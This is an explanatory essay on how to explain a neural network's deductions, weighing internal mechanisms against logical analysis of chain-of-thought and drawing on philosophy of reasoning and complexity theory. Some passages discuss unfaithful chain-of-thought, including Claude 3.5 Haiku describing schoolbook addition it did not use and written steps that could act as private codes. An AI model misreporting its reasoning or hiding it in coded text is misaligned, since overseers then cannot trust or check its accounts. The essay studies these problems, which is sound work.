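# Explaining machine reasoning: network internals or verbal accounts

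## The question and the background it needs

There are two broad ways to explain how a trained neural network draws a conclusion from premises. One describes the network's internal computation, meaning the numbers it holds and how each stage changes them. The other uses formal logic to check the reasoning that a language model writes out in ordinary words. Researchers disagree about whether either is enough on its own. Deduction is a good test case because logic determines in advance which conclusions follow from the premises.

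Here is a small deductive problem. Five rules hold: K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E. Each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false, and an arrow means that if the statement on its left is true, so is the one on its right. Does A→E follow? It does, and the proof takes four steps. Suppose that A is true. Then:

1. A→B holds, so B is true.
2. B→C holds, so C is true.
3. C→D holds, so D is true.
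4. D→E holds, so E is true.

E is therefore true whenever A is, which is what A→E means. The rule K→F isn't needed. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) give this problem in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* as an example of a task they train small networks to do. The rules use the first twenty letters of the alphabet, which allows about 469 billion different problems, far too many for a network to memorize.

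Suppose a network receives the five rules and the question, and outputs "yes". What would explain that answer? The four-step proof shows why "yes" is correct, but it would show this even if the network had output "no". The network could also have reached "yes" without anything like the proof, perhaps by checking only that A stands to the left of some arrow and E to the right of one.

Such a network would fail a contrasting problem from Maltoni and Ferrara. The rules are E→F, C→K, B→C, A→B and D→E, and the question is whether A→F follows. It does not, because the chain from A runs through B and C and ends at K. The arrow-spotting network would again output "yes", because A appears to the left of an arrow and F to the right of one. A shortcut is a regularity like this, which gives right answers on some problems without the reasoning the task calls for.

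### Entailment and inference

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. The running example has seven letters, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways of assigning "true" and "false" to them, and a program can check them all. None of them makes all five rules true and A→E false. The broken chain does have a counterexample, because when A, B, C and K are true and D, E and F are false, all five rules hold but A→F fails.

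Entailment holds whether or not anyone notices it. Inference is an event in which a system moves from premises to a conclusion, at a certain time and through certain causes. Deduction is drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Taken literally, this definition means that even the arrow-spotting network deduces A→E. The definition seems to need a further condition, that the system draws the conclusion *because* it follows from the premises, but it is hard to say what a network must do to meet that condition.

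The gap between the two notions appears in real models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, on one problem from ProofWriter, a collection of deduction puzzles in English. Both reach the correct conclusion, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's written steps twice introduce information that the premises do not support, and a later step contradicts the premises. Its written steps therefore do not establish the conclusion, even though the premises entail it.

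Checking such a text by machine requires formalization, the translation of its sentences into formulas whose entailments a program can test. *LogicTrack* (2026) does this one step at a time. A language model translates each written step's context, background assumptions and new conclusion into formulas, and a logic solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the rest. If the step passes, the conclusion is entailed, but the network may have reached it by a different inference.

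### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in short pieces called tokens. In the running example, each letter and each arrow could be one token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the lists and leaves earlier additions in place, so the lists serve as a memory that all layers share. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe this shared memory, called the residual stream, as the central element of the design.

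Inside the layers, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. For example, a head might copy the B from the rule A→B to the position of the A in the question. Multi-layer perceptrons transform the information collected at each position. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs it uses those scores to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

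Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so the unbroken and the broken chain would produce different activations in the same network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives language models a text listing of another network's weights but no way to run that network, and likens the task to reading a program rather than observing a computation. Most work on internals observes the computation. It looks for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable step, and often tests the finding with an intervention, which means changing an internal state and seeing how the output changes.

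Anything longer than one token takes several forward passes. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, and $\oplus$ means appending the new token to the end. The next pass then starts from the longer text. Nothing else carries over. Working systems do store some intermediate results to save time, but only results that the network could recompute from the text.

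### Why a chain of thought differs from other output

A network can answer the running example in its first forward pass, doing any working across its layers before it produces output. Maltoni and Ferrara call this vertical reasoning. In what they call horizontal reasoning, the network writes intermediate steps before it answers. Apart from some padding, it writes A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, then 1 for "yes" for the running example. For the broken chain, it writes A→B, B→C, C→K, then 0.

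A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can read while producing that answer. It can make each pass easier, because once the model has written B→C, the next pass only has to find a rule that begins with C.

The procedure feeds every token back in, including the final "yes". The chain of thought is special because it comes before the answer, so the pass that produces the answer has the written steps among its inputs. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes how recent reasoning models, trained to write at length before answering, enclose the chain of thought in special tags.

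Text that comes before an answer can change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used three language models in place of people in an experiment on affordable housing. Asking for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices examined. Some of these changes may come from the altered request rather than the rationale itself, but either way, a rationale requested like this is not simply a record of the choice the model would have made without it.

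Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down results, leave out most of the mental work behind them, and perhaps use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. They would need the board to solve the problem, but it would be a poor record of how they solved it.

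The same paper gives a numerical version. A program computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), calculating each new one from the earlier ones. It would work equally well if it added ten to every number it wrote and subtracted ten whenever it read one back. An observer would then see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would still use those figures to produce the right result. The example shows only that an answer can depend on written steps that do not mean what they appear to mean. Whether language models use such private codes is an empirical question.

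### Three kinds of verbal account

A verbal account is any natural-language text that someone offers as a statement of how a system reached its answer. A chain of thought is often used this way, as are two other kinds of text. People frequently discuss all three without distinguishing them.

An after-the-fact explanation is one that a model gives after it has answered. Suppose the network outputs "yes" and a user asks why. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the network generates its reply by more next-token prediction, with the earlier answer now part of the input. The explanation may be true, but it came too late to have helped produce the answer.

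*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a well-known case among the failures of chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When researchers asked how it had obtained the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. But the model gave this description after doing the sum, so the case is no evidence about text that a model writes while working towards an answer.

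The remaining kind of account is written by a second model, which takes activations from the first and turns them into sentences. Given activations from the middle layers of a network working on the running example, it might produce "the chain from A has reached C". Barez and colleagues call this technique "activation verbalisation" and count it among the methods that are efficient but give only a coarse or correlational picture. It involves both internals and words, since it describes activations in text.

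### Faithful and complete

An account is faithful if it correctly states what produced the answer, and complete if it includes everything that influenced the answer. Neither property is the same as being convincing. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that readers find plausible from those that match the process, and notes that people also give persuasive reasons for their choices when experimenters have secretly changed the outcomes.

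Faithfulness is also different from logical validity. Suppose the arrow-spotting network answers "yes" and its answer comes with the four-step proof. The proof is valid, but it is a false account of how that network reached its answer. The explanation "A is on the left of an arrow and E is on the right of one, so yes" would be faithful, even though the argument is invalid.

An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. Suppose the prompt also mentions a professor who thinks the answer is yes. The network does follow the arrows from A to E, but it would have answered "no" without that remark. A text that gives only the four steps describes them correctly but omits the remark, which changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a text should be called incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a transformer's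 computation is spread over many components at once and turning it into a line of prose always loses something.

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness differently. They require an account to meet four conditions: its steps make a difference to the answer, the answer depends on the stated reasoning, the account discloses all the critical causes, and the reasoning is sound. Completeness is therefore part of faithfulness, and the text that omits the professor is unfaithful. They are inconsistent about soundness. They first call it "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly, but then include it among conditions that are jointly necessary. They do not require a report of every internal operation, which no text of readable length could supply. Still, the same text can be faithful under one definition and unfaithful under the other, so published rates of "unfaithfulness"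 depend on which definition the researchers used.

### The positions

According to one strong position, only a network's internals can explain its answer, because the answer is the outcome of a computation and explaining it means saying what the weights and activations did. Levy and colleagues come close to this view when they urge researchers to decode reasoning tokens as the state of a computation instead of reading them as text.

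The opposite position is that only logical analysis of the verbal account explains reasoning, because an explanation has to give reasons from which the conclusion follows. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* supports part of this position, since it holds that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons at the level of content rather than a trace of activations. *TRUE* (2026) redefines an explanation as a series of steps that an independent program can carry out to recover the answer without seeing the original problem. Perrier (2025) goes further in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*. He argues that if a chain of thought converts into a formal proof in which every step passes a mechanical check, the proof is a strong certificate that the text is faithful to the computation, though he would also allow the same method to be applied to circuits.

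Several more modest views lie between these. In *PCRLLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim only that logic can validate a model's outputs while the model itself remains a black box. Barez and colleagues accept a chain of thought as an explanation, or as part of one, once causal tests support it, and Zaman and Srivastava want several such tests used together. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes the network itself in terms of reasons, by computing how strongly each neuron supports a given proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2.

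## What an explanation of a piece of reasoning has to do

The two strong positions start from different questions. One is why A→E follows from the five rules, and the other is why the network output "yes". A perfect answer to one may not help answer the other. Philosophers argued about how the two questions are connected long before language models existed, and most of what they said applies to networks with little change.

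### What a proof leaves out

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued for decades that logic is not a theory of reasoning. His book *Change in View* (1986) begins by distinguishing inference from entailment, which he calls implication. *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) had already described reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs, which removes old ones as well as adding new ones.

His main example is modus ponens, the rule that p and "if p then q" together imply q. The rule has no exceptions, but a person who believes both premises should not always go on to believe q. If q is absurd, it may be wiser to drop one of the premises. If q is trivial, believing it only clutters the mind.

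The running example has plenty of potential clutter. Its five rules entail eleven arrows between different letters (the rules themselves and six more) and infinitely many longer statements, such as "if A, then B or K". Logic does not determine that A→E is the one to derive, or how to derive it. A system could work forwards from A, as the four-step proof does, or backwards from E, looking for a rule that ends in E and then for one that ends in D.

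Harman's account of reasoning as belief revision suits people better than this task, because a network that receives the rules as a puzzle need not believe them. Critics have objected that people's reasoning does not always revise a belief either, but the distinction between entailment and inference still holds.

A proof can also differ in structure from the inference that led to it. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, points out that a linear argument may come from a nonlinear process. He cites experiments with simulated trials in which subjects disagreed about the verdict but each was very confident in their own. Their opinions on general matters, such as how far to trust a certain kind of eyewitness identification, had shifted during the process. A written argument from the reliability of eyewitnesses to the verdict would hide any influence that leaning towards a verdict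 had on opinions about eyewitnesses.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) gives the classic reason to think that a longer proof could not close the gap. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise then asks why it must accept the conclusion given these three premises. Achilles adds another conditional, and the same thing happens. Some months later, Achilles has written about a thousand steps in his notebook, and the Tortoise still hasn't drawn the conclusion.

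On Harman's reading, the Tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, and no premise can supply one. In a network, that readiness depends on the weights. Adding "if X→Y and Y→Z, then X→Z" to the prompt gives the network one more sentence to process, and the weights determine whether it helps.

Harman adds that the point has no special connection with logic. A network that infers B→A from A→B also has a readiness to make that inference, even though the inference is invalid. So finding the mechanism behind an inference does not by itself show that the inference is valid.

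### Having a reason and acting because of it

Suppose a woman wants exercise and also wants to avoid a colleague who is standing by the lift. Both are reasons to take the stairs, but she takes them only because of the colleague. Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) concerns this difference between having a reason and acting for it. His answer, as summarized in the lecture notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, is that a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind, and that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, he was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again.

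A network could be in the woman's position. One group of its components might follow the chain from A to E while another uses the arrow-spotting shortcut, with both results supporting "yes". If the last layer uses only the arrow-spotting result, the network answers "yes" because of the shortcut, even though it also traced the chain correctly.

Interventions can separate these possibilities. Under the standard definition, given in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while every other variable stays fixed. If each route can produce "yes" without the other, switching off either one leaves the answer unchanged, and an experimenter who neglects this last condition, as is easy to do, might conclude that neither route matters. The experimenter has to keep one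 route disabled while testing the other.

Some philosophers think Davidson's argument proves less than he believed. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that he can explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another only by adding that the first was stronger, and that people who deny that reasons are causes can give the same explanation. This objection seems weaker for networks, since it is hard to see what the strength of a route could be apart from how much it contributes to the output.

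Davidson himself found a more serious difficulty, and the philosopher Bill Brewer retells his example. A climber desperately wants to be rid of the weight of her partner on the rope. She realizes that letting go would do this. The thought unnerves her, her grip loosens, and he falls. Her desire and belief caused the fall and gave her a reason to let go, but she did not let go *for* that reason.

The same thing could happen in a network. Suppose it traces the chain and records the result in a group of activations so large that they overload the next layer, and an overloaded layer always leads to "yes". A state that means "the chain reaches E" would then cause a correct answer, but its meaning would be irrelevant, because an equally large state that meant "the chain stops at K" would also lead to "yes". An experimenter could detect this by changing which letter the activations represent while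 keeping their size the same.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing machine needs to be described at three levels. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this scheme to neural networks, and the scheme fits the running example well.

The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A network that solves these problems properly computes whether a path of arrows leads from the first letter in the question to the second. This is the right thing to compute because, for rules of this simple form, X→Y follows exactly when such a path exists. If there is a path, chaining the rules along it proves X→Y. If there is none, we can set X and every letter reachable from it to true, and all the others to false. Every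 rule then holds, because none leads from a true letter to a false one, but X is true and Y is false. For the broken chain, this method produces the counterexample given earlier.

The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes. One algorithm follows one arrow at a time and needs four steps to get from A to E. Another joins neighbouring arrows in parallel, getting A→C and C→E in the first round and A→E in the second. Both compute the same thing, but the proof as usually written resembles only the first algorithm.

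The implementation level consists of matrix multiplications and the chips that carry them out. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, researchers know this level almost completely because they can read every weight and activation exactly. They still don't understand the systems. So "the internals" can mean either the full record of weights and activations, which researchers already have, or the algorithm, which they have to discover.

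### The argument that only logical analysis explains

The claim that only a logical analysis of a system's words can explain its deductions would follow from four premises:

1. To explain a deduction is to show why its conclusion follows.
2. Following is a relation between contents, meaning what the premises and the conclusion state.
3. The numbers in a network do not state anything.
4. The sentences that the system produces do.

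This is a reconstruction. Its premises have separate supporters, and none of the philosophers discussed here draws the conclusion.

Wilfrid Sellars comes closest to the premise about explaining a deduction. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that to call a state knowledge is not to describe it empirically but to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Similarly, calling an event a deduction applies a standard of justification that no list of physical causes contains. But Sellars also thought inner causes mattered. In the same essay, he tells a story in which people first come to speak of thoughts as inner episodes, modelled on speech, because such episodes explain intelligent behaviour.

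Harman accepts the premise about contents, since he treats implication as a relation among propositions, but he would reject premise 1. Showing why a conclusion follows explains a fact about propositions, not why someone drew it. I think this objection is decisive against premise 1 as it stands.

 It leaves open a weaker version, that showing why the conclusion follows is one part of explaining a deduction.

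Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argues that network units joined by connections need not have the *structure* on which inference depends. This differs from the premise about numbers, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that the units can have content. A network could have one unit for "A→B and B→C" and a connection from it to a unit for "A→C", but nothing in this design guarantees that the network can also get from "D→E and E→F" to "D→F". People who can make one of these inferences can make the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this is because thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and thinking operates on the parts. A network could be built to work that way too, but they say it would then merely implement a symbol-processing system, and the psychological explanation would come from the rules for the symbols.

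Paul Smolensky replied that the symbolic rules are only approximately true of a network, much as Newton's mechanics is approximately true of a world that obeys quantum mechanics. If so, the lower level is more than an implementation, because it explains the cases in which the rules fail. He also showed how a network could represent structure without giving each symbol a place of its own:

$$\mathbf{v}(A\to B)=\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{l}+\mathbf{b}\otimes\mathbf{r}$$

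Here $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are lists of numbers for the two letters, and $\mathbf{l}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are lists for the roles "left of the arrow" and "right of the arrow". The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Adding the two products spreads both letters over the same numbers. If $\mathbf{l}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ have length one and are at right angles, multiplying the sum by $\mathbf{r}$ recovers $\mathbf{b}$ exactly. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that letters recovered in this way are not real parts of the state and so cannot cause an inference. Experiments can help settle this for a trained network. If an experimenter swaps only the $\mathbf{b}$ component for another letter's and the network continues from that letter, the component affects what happens next.

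*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the thing that carries the content, such as a pattern of activations, and the content is what it represents. This distinction is a problem for the premise that numbers are not statements. Numbers are vehicles, but so are ink marks and tokens, which are statements only because of how people or systems use them. If depending on use disqualifies activations, it disqualifies sentences as well.

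A researcher who can decode information from a pattern still has to show that the pattern represents that information. Millière and Buckner compare decoding alone to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which would not show that the pond represents the word. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe better evidence from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One pattern in that model responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers amplified the pattern and asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's, the model named the bridge.

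That pattern corresponds to a thing, though, and entailment holds between whole propositions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) cites a case that comes closer to a proposition. Researchers edited a model's stored association so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The model then wrote that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit also changed related answers, roughly as a change of belief would. This is good evidence against the blanket claim that a network's internals have no propositional content, but it does not show that a network represents the intermediate conclusions of a deduction.

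The running example also depends less on content than most reasoning does. A→E follows no matter what the letters stand for. A network would have to represent which letter is on which side of which arrow, but no facts about the world.

The system's sentences have meanings, but its computation may not use those meanings. For example, the program that added ten to every Catalan number wrote figures with a clear ordinary meaning, but they stood for something else in its computation.

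### The argument that only internals explain

The opposite argument also takes four premises:

1. To explain an event is to state its causes.
2. The computation inside the network causes the answer.
3. A verbal account is an effect of that computation.
4. Effects do not explain their causes.

If all four premises hold, only a description of the computation explains the answer. This argument is again a reconstruction. Davidson supplies the premise about causes for human action. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the premise about computation, writing that the reason for a model's prediction lies within its internal mechanisms. Harman's view of people is similar to premise 3. He suspects that they are never conscious of reasoning itself, only of its intermediate and final results.

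Not every explanation states causes, however. Suppose a thousand differently trained networks search for an assignment that makes the five rules true and A→E false, and none finds one. The best explanation is that no such assignment exists, and this explanation doesn't depend on the networks' weights.

A list of causes also fails to separate reasons from other influences. In Sandis's example, the smell of bread draws someone into a shop to buy a loaf, but the smell is not the person's own reason for buying it. The professor's remark in the earlier example may affect a network in this way. The rules and the remark both change the activations and affect the answer. One has to consider their content to see that A→E follows from the rules but not from the remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour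 an action, and motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. An explanation of reasoning has to cover both kinds and whether they coincide.

A complete causal description may also fail to explain anything. Millière and Buckner note that one could write out a whole language model as an enormous mathematical function, and that this alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. To make the description useful, researchers have to pick out a few components and describe their roles, for example by saying that a head copies the letter to the right of the arrow. That description mentions letters and arrows, so it relies on the contents that, according to the rival argument, numbers don't have.

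Later forward passes take the written steps of a chain of thought as input, so in at least this respect, this kind of verbal account is more than an effect. Experiments are needed to determine how much those steps influence the answer.

The last premise is the weakest, because an account can be an effect of an event and still explain it. A coroner's report, for example, is an effect of a death and can explain the death by stating its causes. Similarly, a model's after-the-fact explanation could state correctly what caused the answer. The objection to such explanations has to be that they are often wrong or that nobody has checked them, not that they are effects.

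### Four hard cases

A system could solve the deduction task using a table with a row for every possible problem, each containing the correct answer and a correct proof. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a similar system that produces intelligent conversation by looking up stored replies. Every proof in the table would pass a logical check, so the check could not be used to distinguish the table from a reasoner. An accurate causal description would be very short: the system found the matching row and printed it. But this wouldn't explain why the printed answers are correct, which depends on how somebody filled in the table. The rows are also independent of each other, so erasing the row for the running example would not change the answer to any other problem, including the same chain with different letters.

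With the arrow-spotting network, a logical analysis of the proof printed beside the answer is again misleading. Examining the internals would reveal that the network checks only the two sides of the arrows. But identifying this as a shortcut would require logic, because only logic shows that the answer to the broken chain should be "no". Real networks take similar shortcuts. Budding mentions an image classifier that recognized horses by a watermark.

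Invalid inferences are harder to explain on the logical view. Suppose a network answers "yes" to the broken chain. If explaining a deduction means showing why its conclusion follows, this one can't be explained, because its conclusion doesn't follow. A logician can still find the mistake in the written reasoning, perhaps a step that uses C→D when the problem contains only C→K, but that doesn't explain why the network made it. The cause might be that C→D was common in training, or that an attention head copied from the wrong position. But calling a step a mistake or a position wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with, and the activations do not supply one.

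The remaining case comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke asked what makes it true that someone has been adding all along, rather than following a different rule that agrees with addition on every sum the person has done so far. Budding gives a version for networks, in which a classifier that separates cats from dogs might conform to a rule about ears or a rule about pupils, and its correct answers fit both.

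Suppose a network doing the deduction task has correctly answered every problem with a path of up to four arrows. It might be following the rule "say yes if there is a path" or the rule "say yes if there is a path of at most four arrows". If it then answers "no" to a problem with a path of five arrows, it may have misapplied the first rule or correctly applied the second.

Budding's answer to this kind of problem draws on the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 defined tacit knowledge as something between explicitly storing a rule and merely behaving in line with it. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure inside it that guides its behaviour. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions, but Budding argues that transformers can. Requiring such a structure narrows the choice of explanations considerably. It excludes the lookup table,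 for instance, and an intervention could distinguish a network that attends to ears from one that attends to pupils.

Suppose researchers find four layers, each of which follows one arrow. They can now predict exactly that the network will answer "no" when a path has a fifth arrow, but this may not settle which rule the network was following. They could still describe the four layers as a limited device for finding paths of any length, just as a pocket calculator is a device for adding even though its display has room for only so many digits. People can call the calculator an adding machine partly because its makers intended it to add. Nobody designed the network's algorithm, so its training task, or the use that people make of it, has to take the place of the makers' intention. Still, the answer "no" is wrong whichever rule the network was following, because the meaning of the arrow fixes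 the right answer.

### Views in between

David Chalmers has proposed describing the inside of an AI system in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. According to *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, he argued in 2025 that researchers should aim to find and log the propositions that describe a system's goals and models of the world. He also said that no broad and reliable technique for this exists yet. For the running example, a log might read "the chain from A has reached B", then "the chain from A has reached C". The proposal combines the two kinds of explanation, because researchers could use logic to check the entries against each other, while the truth of each entry would depend on the activations.

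Carroll's story shows that such a log could omit the mechanism that took the system from one entry to the next. Achilles' notebook was also a list of propositions that the Tortoise accepted. An explanation needs both the entries and the mechanism.

Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb, in the same paper, calculate contents directly from activations. They start with a set of possible situations, which they call worlds, and treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. One proposition then entails another if every world in its set is also in the other's. To interpret a neuron, they record its activation in each world, multiply the probability of that world by $e$ raised to the activation, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition $P$ is

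$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{odds of }P\text{ afterwards}}{\text{odds of }P\text{ beforehand}}$$

Suppose the worlds are four equally likely deduction problems, and let $P$ be "the conclusion follows", which is true in two of them. If a neuron has activation 1 on those two and −1 on the others, the odds of $P$ rise from 1 to $e^2$, so the neuron supports $P$ with strength 1. If we add two broken chains, and the neuron also has activation 1 on these because it responds only to arrows, its strength for $P$ falls to about 0.28. The method's results therefore depend on the choice of worlds, and with only the first four problems it would misidentify a neuron that responds to arrows as one that detects valid conclusions.

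Hornischer and Leitgeb tested their interpretations by intervening on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, the network then never predicted that digit. Making it predict a chosen digit was harder and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten. The neurons clearly affect the answer in roughly the expected way. But the pushes were large, three to five times a neuron's current activation, and may have put the network into states it never enters on its own.

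Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks already contain explanations, which research has to extract. A network's "ur-explanation" is their name for the ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of its learned structures. An account is *explanatorily faithful* over a range of inputs to the extent that its intermediate stages match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching only the outputs is not enough. This rules out the four-step proof as an account of the arrow-spotting network, even on problems where both lead to "yes".

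They use the word "explanation" broadly. The ur-explanation of the arrow-spotting network is that it spots arrows, which explains the network's output but gives no good reason to believe that output. They acknowledge that networks may memorize answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb, and that their approach depends on a conjecture. This conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize.

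They also think that a network has only one fundamental explanation. Williams and colleagues disagree. They see no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as a biologist may study a cell, an organ or a whole animal depending on the question. In the running example, "this head copies B", "each layer follows one arrow" and "the network finds paths" could all be true. This pluralist view seems more plausible, provided that every description still has to pass causal tests.

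Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers, which depend on concepts, facts and principles. A network would have something like a concept of B if it recognized B on either side of an arrow. It would represent a fact if it registered that this problem contains B→C. It would have grasped a principle if one circuit could link any such rules together. Their main evidence for principles includes "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Its internal complexity falls as this happens, which suggests that a simpler general method has replaced the memorized cases. But they warn that language models run different mechanisms in parallel. Finding a circuit that follows chains would therefore not show that the model had stopped spotting arrows.

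### Six requirements

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations of these models by level of organization, mode of analysis, the period they cover and how widely they generalize. An explanation of one answer need not do everything that an explanation of a general ability does. The arguments and cases above support the following requirements for explaining a network's deductions. Several descriptions might meet these requirements together.

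1. Causal truth. The explanation identifies what produced the answer, and changing those things changes the answer as the explanation predicts. Where two routes lead to the same answer, it covers both.
2. Content. It states what the relevant internal states represent, such as "the chain from A has reached C". There is evidence that this content makes the difference, and not some other property such as the size of the activations.
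3. Bearing on validity. It shows whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether the network's method gives correct answers because it is sensitive to that or for some unrelated reason.
4. Coverage of errors and altered cases. It accounts for wrong answers as well as right ones. It also predicts what the network will do if, for example, C→K replaces C→D.
5. Generality. It applies to other letters, other orders of the rules and other lengths of chain, and it specifies where the method breaks down. "The system found the matching row" fails this requirement.
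6. Intelligibility. A person can follow the explanation and use it to work out what the network will do without running it. A printout of all the weights and activations would fail, even though it contains every number in the computation.

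## What a network can deduce without writing anything down

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can do only a limited number of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Each layer can do a huge amount of work at once because it processes every position in the text in parallel, but a longer problem only adds positions and leaves the number of layers the same. If a deduction needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the intermediate results have to be stored outside the pass, most obviously in the written text.

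### What one forward pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proving that every problem a fixed-depth transformer can solve in a single pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class is defined using circuits, which are gates joined by wires. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. For example, an "at most three" gate outputs 0 on the input 110011, which contains four ones. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of that length.

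TC⁰ contains the problems that a large enough team of simple workers could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. These include taking a majority vote, multiplying, dividing, and checking a written proof like the one for A→E. To check the proof, the workers can confirm all at once that each link is among the rules and starts where the last one ended. Finding the proof seems to be harder than checking it.

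The theorem holds because each layer only does arithmetic on fairly short numbers, which shallow circuits can also do, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of binary digits in each number grow with the logarithm of the input length, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real system uses. Some earlier papers had shown that transformers can compute anything a computer can, but those papers assumed infinite precision.

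### Rules with one premise and rules with several

In the running example every rule has one premise, so the task amounts to finding a path of arrows. Horn rules may have several premises, all of which must be true before the conclusion follows. Here are five, with ∧ for "and":

1. A→B
2. A→C
3. B∧C→D
4. B∧D→K
5. D∧K→E

A→E follows from the rules. If A is true, then B and C are true, which makes D true. B and D make K true, and D and K make E true. Without rule 4, A→E no longer follows because nothing establishes K, although arrows still seem to lead from A through B and D to E.

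A chain of one-premise rules is easy to divide. One worker can derive A→C from the first half of the chain while another derives C→E from the second half, without either needing the other's result. Each partial result is an arrow between two letters. Twenty letters allow only 400 such arrows, so the workers can keep a table of them all.

The Horn problem is harder to divide. A worker who sees only rule 5 can report only that D leads to E if K is also true. Whether K is true depends on other rules, which may add conditions of their own. In this small problem the conditions soon merge, but in a larger one they can accumulate until a partial result has almost any set of letters as its premises. With twenty letters there are about 21 million possible partial results, and each extra letter more than doubles the number. The workers could instead start from A and move forwards, but then they couldn't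 begin a round until the previous one was finished.

The example doesn't rule out a cleverer parallel method, but there is evidence against one. Horn problems are *complete* for P, the class of problems that a program can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input length, so every problem in P can be translated into Horn rules with little computation. A fast parallel method for Horn rules would therefore give one for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

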